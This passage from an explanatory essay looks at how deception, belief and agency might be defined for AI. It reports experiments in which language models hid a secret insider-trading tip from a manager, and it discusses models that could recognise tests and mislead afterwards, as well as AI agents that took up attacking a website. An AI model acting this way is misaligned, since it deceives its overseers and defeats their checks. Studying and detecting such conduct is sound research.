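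The theory's account of intentions is less developed. The main theorems use a single distribution for both what an agent expects and what it wants, so they cannot distinguish someone who dreads rain from someone who hopes for it if both expect it. Comparing the group with each member's own distribution is also questionable. If Ana could decide alone and wanted to maximize her utility, she would stay in every night, and no group could improve on that. The theory also fixes the weights in advance and covers only a single moment, so it cannot describe bargaining or a company's efforts to make its staff loyal.

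Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into hostility. If a helpful component gains weight while the overall distribution barely changes, either other helpful components must lose weight or an opposing one must gain it. They present this as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such components in a particular model.

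### Category theory

*Category theory* is the branch of mathematics most directly concerned with putting things together. It describes a subject by its objects, the arrows between them, and the rule for joining one arrow to the next. When Kulveit asked Claude which existing theories might meet his requirements, Claude suggested category theory, saying that it was good at keeping wholes and parts the same type but might abstract away intentions.

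The mathematician John Baez's work supports both points. In 2015 he and Brendan Fong used category theory to describe electrical circuits with terminals that can connect to other circuits. For example, a 2-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor joined end to end form a circuit that behaves at its terminals like a single 5-ohm resistor. Baez and Fong proved in general that the outward behaviour of a joined circuit depends only on the outward behaviour of its parts. Baez and Blake Pollard later extended the approach to networks of chemical reactions. The approach could therefore help biologists assemble a model of *E. coli* from its reactions, but it doesn't identify what the bacterium is trying to do.

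Other researchers have applied category theory to agents directly. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced *Cartesian frames*, tables with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each thing its environment could do, and the resulting world in each cell. The boundary between agent and environment can be redrawn. Suppose a safe opens only if two clerks both turn their keys. Treated as one agent, the clerks can ensure that it opens or stays shut. If one clerk is treated as part of the environment, the other can only ensure that it stays shut. Redrawing the boundary in this way gives "subagent" an exact meaning, but Kulveit thinks the tables suit actions better than beliefs or goals. In 2018 Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges and colleagues published a way to build large games out of smaller ones, but it produces a larger game rather than a larger player. So far category theory has given researchers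 useful definitions of how agents fit together, but they have learned little from it about what a composite agent wants.

### A missing tool or a missing idea

Emmy's choice between two bills shows two of the signs that a concept needs new mathematics. The first is that people can write down a sentence that existing theories can't interpret, such as "If Emmy took the $5, she would get $5" when Emmy can prove that she will take the $10. Conditional probability gives 0/0. In ordinary logic the sentence is true, but so is "If Emmy took the $5, she would get a million dollars". Pearl's interventions give the right answer here, but they set an action from outside. If a copy of Emmy runs the same code, an intervention on her action leaves the copy's action unchanged, and she should doubt that it would stay the same. The second sign is that independent approaches fail at the same point, whether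 they use probabilities, proofs or a little added uncertainty.

Yet it would be hard to find a smaller case than one agent and two bills, which suggests that the field is missing an idea rather than a tool. The history of Löbian cooperation suggests the same. Löb's theorem had been in print for almost sixty years before Barasz and colleagues published their result, and they needed little more than the theorem and the question of what programs would do if they could read each other. Logical induction looks more like a new tool, because so many properties that people wanted followed from it at once, but it has not led to as many answers about how an embedded agent should choose.

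Each attempt to describe agents made of agents leaves out something different. Cartesian frames lack goals, composed games lack a top-level player, and pooled distributions lack strategy. This suggests that the concept has several loosely related meanings, or that researchers have too few agreed examples. Before looking for new mathematics, they could agree on a few small cases, such as whether a particular firm with two employees treats them kindly.

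## Definitions of deception and what they leave open

Many philosophers hold that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Suppose a seller wants a buyer to pay full price for a used car with a worn gearbox. On this definition, the seller deceives the buyer by intentionally causing the buyer to believe that the gearbox is sound, if the seller does not believe it. But people dispute nearly every part of this definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that not even lying has a universally accepted one. Engineers often work without a formal definition of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 percent gave none.

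Four versions of the sale bring out the differences:

1. A lie: the seller knows about the gearbox and says that it is sound.
2. An honest mistake: the seller's mechanic missed the wear, and the seller sincerely says that the gearbox is sound.
3. A misleading truth: the seller knows about the gearbox and says only that the car ran all last year without trouble, which is true.
4. A script: a dealer's employee knows about the gearbox and reads out the dealer's sales script, which describes it as sound. The employee earns a fixed wage and would read the script whatever the buyer did.

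### Lies in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, represents an agent's beliefs by the situations the agent considers possible. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of them. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, uses this logic to classify what people say. Someone who says *p* is truthful if they believe *p*, lying if they believe *p* is false, and bluffing if they are unsure. Other logicians call bluffing "bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The lying seller and the mistaken seller say the same words and differ only in what they believe.

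The logic can also track how a lie changes what people believe. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that both are whole numbers, zero or more, that differ by one. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. This would be true if he had 1, because Anne would then have 0 or 2, and 0 has been ruled out. Anne therefore concludes that he has 1 and announces, mistakenly but sincerely, that she knows his number. Until then Bill thought that she might have 2 or 4. With a 4 she could not have drawn a conclusion like this, so he now knows that she has 2, and his lie has become true.

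Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out intention. Chiaki Sakama and colleagues included it in 2010, in a definition of lying that Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, considers the best of those he reviewed. With *s* for the seller, *b* for the buyer and *p* for "the gearbox is sound", the seller lies if

Says(*s*, *b*, *p*) and Believes(*s*, not *p*) and Intends(*s*, Believes(*b*, *p*)).

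Deception is harder to define because it has to succeed, and because it does not require a false statement, or even any statement. Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition replaces the first part of the formula with Believes(*b*, *p*). But all three parts can be true when the seller has not deceived anyone, for example if a friend has already convinced the buyer that the car is fine and the buyer ignores everything the seller says. Heidenreich found that every definition of deception he reviewed failed at least one condition that most philosophers accept.

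These logics also provide no way to find out whether the seller intends anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) points out that they usually give rules for reasoning about intention without defining it in simpler terms.

### Why the buyer believes the seller

In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a message, and a receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule and then acts. Suppose that 90 percent of the cars for sale have sound gearboxes, and that every seller claims to have one. A buyer gains $1,000 from a sound car and loses $3,000 on a faulty one. Because every seller makes the same claim, the buyer learns nothing from it, expects to gain 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $3,000 = $600, and buys. The seller of a faulty car can lie and still make the sale because most other sellers are telling the truth. If more than a quarter of the gearboxes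 were faulty, buyers would expect a loss and stop buying.

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) notes that a sender can produce a specific false belief even in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The buyer in the example judges the odds correctly but still treats a faulty car as sound.

Signalling games need only probabilities and payoffs, so biologists and philosophers have used them to define deception without intention. Such a definition can cover fireflies and butterflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey but presumably don't intend to (Fallis and Lewis, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, 2017). According to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, deception occurs when a sender systematically conveys misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense (summarized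 in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, 2020).

Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that some perfectly cooperative signalling meets these conditions. Something similar could happen on a website that lets sellers label cars only "good" or "poor". Buyers will expect a "good" car to be average for that group, so they will regularly pay too much for the worst cars in it. Yet both sides may be using the two labels as well as possible.

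### Would the seller have lied anyway?

Ward and colleagues published a definition of deception in 2023 that combines belief, cause and intention. It uses causal games, which are Pearl's causal graphs with decisions and payoffs for several agents. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, *S* deceives *T* about *p* if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes *p*, and *S* does not believe *p*.

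The definition makes belief and intention depend on what agents would do if things were different. An agent believes *p* if it acts as though it had observed that *p* is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that *p* is false. It intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy to do something else had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Suppose the seller makes $500 from the sale and dislikes lying as much as losing $50. Lying is then worth $450. Admitting the fault is worth nothing, because the buyer will leave. If the buyer were certain to buy the car anyway, admitting the fault would be worth $500 and the seller would have no reason to lie. The seller therefore lies to make the buyer buy. The buyer may also recommend the seller to a neighbour, but if the seller doesn't care about this, it is only a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not make honesty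 any more attractive.

Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper makes the test for intention general. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes *Y* if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E_π[*U*] ≤ E_π′[*U*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π],

where *U* is the agent's utility and *Y* is no larger than it needs to be. In the example, the two sides are $450 and $500. The definition allows several outcomes in *Y* because people often have more than one reason to act. A seller who lies for both a profit and a bonus might go on lying for the bonus if only the profit were guaranteed. Guaranteeing both would remove the reason to lie, so the seller intends both. Requiring *Y* to be as small as possible keeps out side effects such as the recommendation.

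Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A seller who knows that the friend has already settled the matter therefore does not intentionally cause the purchase.

The 2023 definition counts both the lie and the misleading truth as deception, since it does not require the seller to say anything false. The dealer who wrote the script deceives the buyer, but the employee who reads it does not, because the employee would read the same words even if the sale were guaranteed. The honest mistake is a closer call, because the mistaken seller also speaks to make the sale and the buyer's belief is also false. The only reason it isn't deception is that the seller believes the gearbox is sound.

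That makes the test for belief very important, and the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose the mistaken seller is also a crook, who would have called the gearbox sound even after seeing the wear. Because the sales talk would be the same either way, an observer who judged by it alone would decide that the seller does not believe the gearbox is sound and is therefore a deceiver. To find out what the seller really believes, the observer has to look at another choice that depends on that belief, such as whether the seller would take the car on a long family holiday.

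### Dropping intention

The survey *AI Deception* (2025), by a team led from Peking University, defines deception by its effects to avoid deciding whether an AI system has intentions. A sender's signal is deceptive if the receiver's response is rational given what the receiver believes, that belief differs from the sender's, and the response actually or potentially benefits the sender, even indirectly.

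Language models also make errors that happen to please users, such as inventing an impressive reference. The survey counts these as deception only if they resemble a strategy. The model must be more likely to make them when they bring a benefit, repeat them in similar situations, and thereby influence what people do.

The lie and the misleading truth easily meet the three conditions. The script probably does too, since an employee whose firm sells more cars is more likely to keep their job.

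Whether an honest mistake counts as deception depends on which part of the survey one uses. The summary describes deception as causing false beliefs that benefit the system. A seller whose mechanic keeps overlooking faults, but only in cars that are for sale, might well fit that description. The formal conditions compare the buyer's belief with the seller's, and in an honest mistake the two agree.

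If the seller wrongly thinks the gearbox is worn but calls it sound, the buyer gains a true belief that the seller does not share. This can count as deception under the formal conditions, but not under the causal-game definition, which requires the buyer's belief to be false. So even a definition designed to avoid mental states depends on what the seller believes.

### Looking for a deceptive mechanism

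Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that behaviour can look deceptive even when the mechanism that produced it is not. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit it, but chance determined both choices, not their effect on anyone's beliefs. He defines deceit as producing an output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which someone else may have supplied.

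One way to look for such an intent is to vary whether the recipient can still be misled. Shkolnikov had two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger, then asked each whether it had received non-public information. In some runs Shkolnikov told the models that the manager reading the report already knew about the tip, and in others that she did not. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though concealment brought no financial gain.

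These averages depend heavily on wording, since the differences were 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. The models' preferences seem to depend on whether Amy could be misled, but this experiment gives no stable figure for how much.

Shkolnikov also warns against reading too much into a single false answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and software usually picks one partly at random. In another experiment, the models were given an equipment log with seven warnings and had to say whether there were more than five. When the software could pick the false answer at all, it did so about one time in five, often even though the model had given the true answer a higher score.

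By this account, the lie and the misleading truth are deceit if the seller chose the words because they would mislead. The honest mistake is not, since the seller says what they believe. The employee's script is misleading, but the strategy came from the dealer. Shkolnikov found that the source of a strategy matters for language models too. Telling Alpha to hide the tip, rather than giving it only a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful, raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

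The three approaches give these verdicts:

| Version | Causal games | Functional definition | Mechanism-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Deception | Deception | Deceit, if the seller chose the words because they mislead |
| Honest mistake | Not deception, because the seller believes the claim | Not deception by the formal conditions, but possibly by the summary | Not deceit |
| Misleading truth | Deception | Deception | Deceit, if the seller chose the words because they mislead |
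| Script | Not deception by the employee | Deception, if sales help the employee even indirectly | Not deceit by the employee, whose strategy came from the dealer |

The causal-game definition and the mechanism-based account differ if the employee reads the script to earn a commission. The employee then deceives the buyer under the causal-game definition. Shkolnikov could agree, but would add that this is no evidence that the employee can devise a deceptive strategy alone.

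### What a language model believes

We can stipulate what the seller believes in the car example, but we have to find out what an AI system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes a practical view of belief, on which a system believes something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals, because observers know roughly what a hungry dog wants and can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. They also have only words to go on if the model just chats. A seller who praises the gearbox but refuses to drive the car reveals that the praise was insincere, but when a model contradicts itself, the contradiction doesn't show which statement, if either, it believes.

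Language models' beliefs also seem to change with context much more than people's do. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to drop the new identity. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

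In another test, Gemini played a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The prompt implied a security incident, but Gemini assured the President that everything was secure. The test's benchmark would label this answer dishonest. But Gemini surrounded the assurance with descriptions of the agent's ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if writing a story, and an author who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying to the reader.

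Uncertainty about belief also affects the test for intention. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. More plausibly, GPT-4 had not recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what GPT-4 believed before C-4 was mentioned.

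All this makes it hard to build and test a deception detector. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they are confident are deceptive and others they are confident are honest. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a gearbox is worn, and in another, with a different prompt, that it is sound. The second answer could be a lie, a performance or a sincere change of mind. If a detector doesn't flag that answer, nobody can tell whether it missed a lie or there was no lie to find.

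*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. To find out what the model considers false, it compares the model's answer to one question with its later answer to an easier one. Shkolnikov objects that the new question changes the model's state, so the later answer may not reveal an earlier belief.

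He demonstrated this with a guessing game. The models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten. Every run had contained the same text up to that question, so each model had been in the same state every time and could not have made different choices. Their answers were therefore no proof that they had made a secret choice. When the prompt instead told them which option was their secret choice, they later gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability, which showed that they could keep a secret.

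Another idea is to train a chosen belief into a model, for example with invented documents in which the belief is true. This doesn't always work, especially for implausible beliefs, and checking whether it worked requires the same doubtful tests. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for its beliefs either, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and a model may deceive someone without writing that down.

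### Missing mathematics, measurements or distinctions

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. People can know exactly what the employee believes and wants and still disagree about whether reading the script is deception. No theorem or measurement would settle that. People can choose a definition to suit their purpose, as the astronomers did with planets. A consumer agency might count the script as deception because the buyer loses money whatever the employee believes or wants, while someone asking whether an AI system invents its own deceptive plans would not.

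Smith and colleagues draw further distinctions between kinds of deception, adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead as a reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. A detector for one kind of deception may not work for the others.

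Even with better distinctions, all three approaches compare what the buyer believes with what the seller believes or knows, and that comparison is hard to make for a language model. The shared difficulty suggests a single obstacle, which might be a missing piece of mathematics. Existing theories fit trained networks badly here. An agent in epistemic logic or a causal game normally keeps its beliefs until it learns something new, but a language model may change its answer because someone reworded the question or gave it a role.

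One can easily make belief depend on context by giving each statement a separate degree of belief for every prompt. After one prompt, Gemini would then believe that it is Qwen, and after another, that it is Gemini. This notation does not settle whether Gemini changed its mind or was only playing a role, and nobody has said precisely what would make either answer correct. I think researchers lack an idea here more than they lack mathematics, though a good idea might need new mathematics.

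More measurements would help. Shkolnikov could test for a secret choice because he knew when one existed, and similar controls could rule out other false explanations. Researchers could also give models more opportunities to act, since a model that says a gearbox is sound and then books a mechanic provides better evidence than one that only talks. But measurements may not always yield a single answer. Smith and colleagues point out that even a person's beliefs are somewhat indefinite. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

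### Managing without mental states

For many purposes, a definition that ignores mental states may be enough. The buyer ends up with a bad gearbox in all four versions of the sale, and a dealer could reduce such cases by checking what buyers believe when they sign. Similarly, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that training models with a measure of "belief misalignment", roughly how far a listener's beliefs end up from the facts, significantly reduced deception. Developers can also measure and reduce flattery without deciding whether a model means to flatter.

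Sahbane and colleagues used the causal-game definition in training, with belief and intention defined purely by behaviour. In one game, the sender sees a number and the receiver bets on it. The sender usually gains when the receiver is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. Preventing the sender from influencing the receiver at all stopped the deception but also kept the sender from being useful. A "shield" that rejected only deceptive policies let the sender learn to report the number honestly. The games were tiny, and the shield had to check every possible situation, which would be impractical in a realistic setting.

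Starace and colleagues propose classifying research on deceptive AI by the harm it could enable, regardless of the researcher's intent, just as laboratories handle a virus according to how dangerous it is. Smith and colleagues, who want to detect strategic deception, concede that a purely behavioural approach might be more fruitful. For example, testers could measure whether a model behaves differently when there are more signs that someone is evaluating it.

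This approach works best when someone can check the facts and the system does not adapt to being checked. A buyer eventually finds out about the gearbox, and a developer can compare a model's claims with a known answer. But a system that recognized tests could answer accurately during them and mislead people afterwards, so testers would need some evidence of what it believed and wanted.

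## Where missing mathematics could come from

To find out what an AI system believes and wants, testers may have to look inside the trained network as well as at its behaviour. Two mathematical theories that did not begin with neural networks already help with this. One has its roots in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and the other in signal processing.

### How common the good settings are

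A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights can fit the training examples perfectly and still give different answers on new examples. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* points in *d* dimensions. For 1,000 pictures of 784 pixels each, 2,784 weights are enough even if the labels are random. Theories that use the number of weights to predict success on new data therefore can't explain why training usually finds a setting that works well.

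Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000, describes how common the good settings are. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, and the right output is always 0. Its loss, a measure of its average error, is then proportional to *w*². If the loss is exactly *w*² and *w* can range from −1 to 1, the loss is at most ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε. For ε = 0.0001, that is 1 percent of the possible settings.

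Now suppose the network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, so that the loss is *a*²*b*². The loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross along the two axes. The settings with a loss of at most ε make up a share

√ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε))

of the square, or 5.6 percent for ε = 0.0001. If the loss were *a*² + *b*², which is zero only at a single point, the share would be πε/4, or 0.008 percent.

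As ε shrinks, the share shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. When the loss has *d* weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is *d*/2, so it is ½ for *w*² and 1 for *a*² + *b*². For *a*²*b*² it is only ½, although that network has two weights.

Calculating λ is hard when the perfect settings cross or touch in complicated ways. The usual method is to change coordinates until the loss takes a simple form. In *a*² + *b*², substituting *b* = *at* turns the loss into *a*²(1 + *t*²), whose second factor is never zero, and turns a small area *da db* into |*a*| *da dt*. If the loss behaves like *u*²ᵏ near *u* = 0 and the area like |*u*|ʰ, then that coordinate contributes (*h* + 1)/(2*k*), and λ is the smallest contribution. Here *h* and *k* are both 1, so λ = 1. The loss *a*²*b*² needs no substitution. Each coordinate already contributes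 ½, and the logarithm appears because the two are tied. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a finite series of substitutions can always reach such a form, which solved a central problem of algebraic geometry. Statisticians found a use for the theorem decades later.

Watanabe's main theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data. After *n* examples, its expected error on new data is about λ/*n*, whereas the classical theory gives *d*/(2*n*). Error here means how much more surprised the learner is, on average, than someone who knows the true probabilities. With 1,000 examples, the network that multiplies by *a* and *b* has an expected error of about 0.0005, half that of an ordinary model with two weights.

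The theorem also applies to the neighbourhood of each perfect solution. The weight that a Bayesian learner gives to a neighbourhood falls roughly like 1/*n*^λ, where *n* is the amount of data and λ is the neighbourhood's coefficient. If one internal mechanism has a coefficient of 10 and another has a coefficient of 12, ten times as much data increases the first one's advantage a hundredfold. The learner therefore comes to prefer simple mechanisms, meaning those that many parameter settings implement almost exactly.

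Researchers can't calculate λ by hand for a network with millions of weights, but they can estimate it near the solution that training reached. They continue training with added noise and measure how far the loss rises on average. If the solution has many flat directions, the weights can move far while the loss rises only a little. Levine reports that these estimates jump at points in training when the network forms new internal structure. Most of this work is on fairly small networks, and researchers have only begun to validate it. They have, however, already used related estimates to pick out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights.

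### The step to gradient descent

Engineers train networks with gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. A Bayesian learner instead averages over all settings. Nobody has proved that gradient descent tends to find the same solutions that count most heavily in that average.

With the loss *a*²*b*², gradient descent and Bayesian learning clearly differ. If the steps are very small, gradient descent keeps *a*² − *b*² constant, so a network that starts at *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5 ends at *a* = 0.62 and *b* = 0. It reaches the centre of the cross only if *a* and *b* start out equal in size. A Bayesian learner puts more and more of its probability near the centre, although very slowly. In practice, engineers calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise could move the weights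 along the axis after they reach it. Levine notes that other researchers have derived noisy gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule, which is encouraging but does not establish which solution noisy gradient descent selects.

Even a proof would leave the main safety question open. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go right" and "get the coin" had fitted the training data equally well, and singular learning theory does not imply that the intended mechanism has the smaller learning coefficient.

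### Reading features from a crowded network

A language model seems to represent millions of features, such as "this text is in French", although each of its layers has only thousands of dimensions. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it stores them as nearly perpendicular directions, which works because few features are active at once. In two dimensions, for example, five features can be arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. If two neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, the network's state is the sum of their arrows, and measuring this sum along either arrow gives 1.31 instead of 1.

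Compressed sensing, developed in the 2000s by Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others, is a theory of how to recover such signals from surprisingly few measurements. Among the lists of strengths that reproduce the measurements, the method chooses the one with the smallest total size. In the pentagon, it correctly recovers any single active feature. It fails when features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, because the sum of their arrows is also −1.62 times the arrow of feature 4. The method chooses feature 4 because 1.62 is less than 1 + 1. To recover *s* active features out of *m*, the number of dimensions has to be roughly proportional to *s* log(*m*/*s*). For 20 active features out of a million, *s* ln(*m*/*s*) is about 216, so a few thousand dimensions should leave plenty of room.

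This result assumes that the directions are known, but a trained network does not come with a list of them. Researchers therefore use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to estimate the directions and the strengths together. Other theorems guarantee the right answer if only a few features are ever active at once and they occur in many different combinations. But in real text, related features tend to occur together. If two features were always active together with equal strength, researchers would see only the sum of their directions, and a single merged feature would explain the data just as well. A feature for "this statement is false" might merge in this way with one for "this passage is fiction", which would be a serious problem for anyone trying to detect lies.

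Levine asks for a theorem on when the method finds the true directions and when it merges them. He also asks how much performance a network must lose if engineers train it to keep its directions further apart. Engineers can to some extent build networks that satisfy a theorem's assumptions, whereas Einstein had an existing geometry to use but could not change gravity to fit it.

When researchers can draw on a finished theory to make a concept precise, they can estimate the remaining work by listing which of the theory's assumptions fail and asking whether anyone could repair or work around them. By that measure, identifying the features a network represents looks fairly tractable. Deception looks less tractable, because even with a perfect list of features, researchers would not know which of them count as beliefs.

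### Levine's problem list

Levine invites mathematicians to build the missing mathematics on purpose. He contrasts an "artisanal" mathematician, who values a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings, with a "civic" one, who also asks which theorems would do people the most good. He wants AI systems to be legible, steerable and cooperative. He calls these terms "intentionally dry" because he thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure the properties they name.

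The paper lists eight open problems, and an online repository has many more. One of the eight is a version of the coin game played along a line. A two-layer network learns to imitate a perfect player, and the coin is placed at random in a small share of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the network's random starting weights, that the network goes right when the coin is on the left. For linear policies, the simplest kind, mathematicians know that the answer depends on how the input describes the scene, not on the starting weights. Nobody knows the answer for networks of ordinary size, or even for a network with only two neurons and a coin that never moves during training.

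Another problem concerns the theorem that a capable agent's choices reveal its world-model. The theorem assumes that an observer can ask the agent unlimited questions and learn the exact probability of each action. Levine asks how many questions are enough if the observer sees only one action per question.

An outsider could recognize a solution to almost any of these problems. The main exception is a problem about gradient descent in simple networks whose loss falls in steps. Between drops, the weights stay near a point where moving in some directions would still lower the loss. The learning coefficient is not defined there, so solvers must first propose a definition. None of the eight problems requires defining agency or deception. Progress on them would therefore show how far researchers can get with existing definitions, but would be poor evidence of how hard the missing ones are to find.

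### Whether a theory of agents needs experiments

Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, rarely sees a use for experiments. In *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), he writes that researchers already know the rules that AI systems follow, including the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but he thinks they don't understand what follows from those rules. He cannot experiment on very powerful agents because they do not exist, and building one would be too dangerous. He compares his work to the theory of computation, pointing out that people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them.

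One reader objected that experiments are how people find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. The famous elegant theories that later proved useful are a misleading guide, because the far more numerous useless ones are forgotten. Humans and current AI models can both be studied, and the models are easy to test. The reader saw little reason to trust a theory of agents about future systems if it has no consequences for either. The reader added that how far any of these systems behave like agents is a factual question, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize.

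Another reader replied that many basic scientific concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, came from thought, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. A third compared the field to string theory, which also has trouble making testable predictions. But someone else reported using an idealized theory of learning to predict that language models could come close to an ideal predictor without special training, and said that a later test seemed to support the prediction.

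Altair had written that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation to build better computers. Two readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a question David Hilbert had posed in pure mathematics, and that Turing's practical work came later. Altair accepted that he might be wrong. The correction removes an example of mathematics built for a practical purpose, but it supports his view that people can define a concept like computation without experiments.

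The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Altair explained that by "experiments" he did not mean all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic. He does not yet have a theory to test, but once he has one that makes strong claims, he plans to apply it.

Researchers can prove theorems from a definition without experiments, but they need examples to choose the definition. For secrecy, a card game played over the telephone was a good enough example. For noise, engineers had to build and use new kinds of radio before they asked the right question. Agency is probably more like noise, since people disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent. Altair's claim that current models do not show what he wants to understand is also weaker than it was in 2025. Since then, hundreds of AI agents have adopted the goal of attacking a website, and researchers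 can study the written record of their reasoning.

### Whether the theory would come in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of this kind of research, has said that too little time is left for it to make much difference. History partly supports him. Kolmogorov published his axioms 18 years after Fréchet separated measure from geometry, and no one had a deadline. Altair had been working for a little over three years when he wrote his essay, and thought he might need a few more years.

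Supporters answer that nobody knows how much time is left, and that governments could create more. Levine suggests that it may be safest not to build superhuman AI until there is a sound science of it, and mentions a bill to ban superintelligence that a member had introduced in the British House of Commons by September 2026. Theoretical work also takes few resources, and theorists have already suggested dangers for experimenters to look for. These are good reasons to begin, but weaker reasons to expect a result in time. For that, the work would need to go much faster than it has in the past, which AI might make possible.

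### What AI does with a fixed statement

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis is that for numbers up to *n*, the difference never gets much larger than √*n*, which is 1,000 here.

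On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17.4 million lines of Lean that he had produced with the company's AI system, Claude. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). People still cannot read the proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years extracting the ideas.

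Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function pairs each point of one line with exactly one point of another, and small movements on either line give small movements on the other. But the reverse function, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so the pairing is not smooth in both directions. Other pairings of the two lines are, such as *y* = *x*. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to construct a space that matches the sphere continuously and show that no pairing between the two is smooth in both directions.

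The AI did this with invariants, quantities that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. One of its two arguments uses lasagna modules. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recalls defining these with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, as part of a programme that the AI's argument follows. The Lean proof uses the other argument, which relies on a different invariant. In the lasagna argument, at least, the AI used a definition that people had made with problems of this kind in mind.

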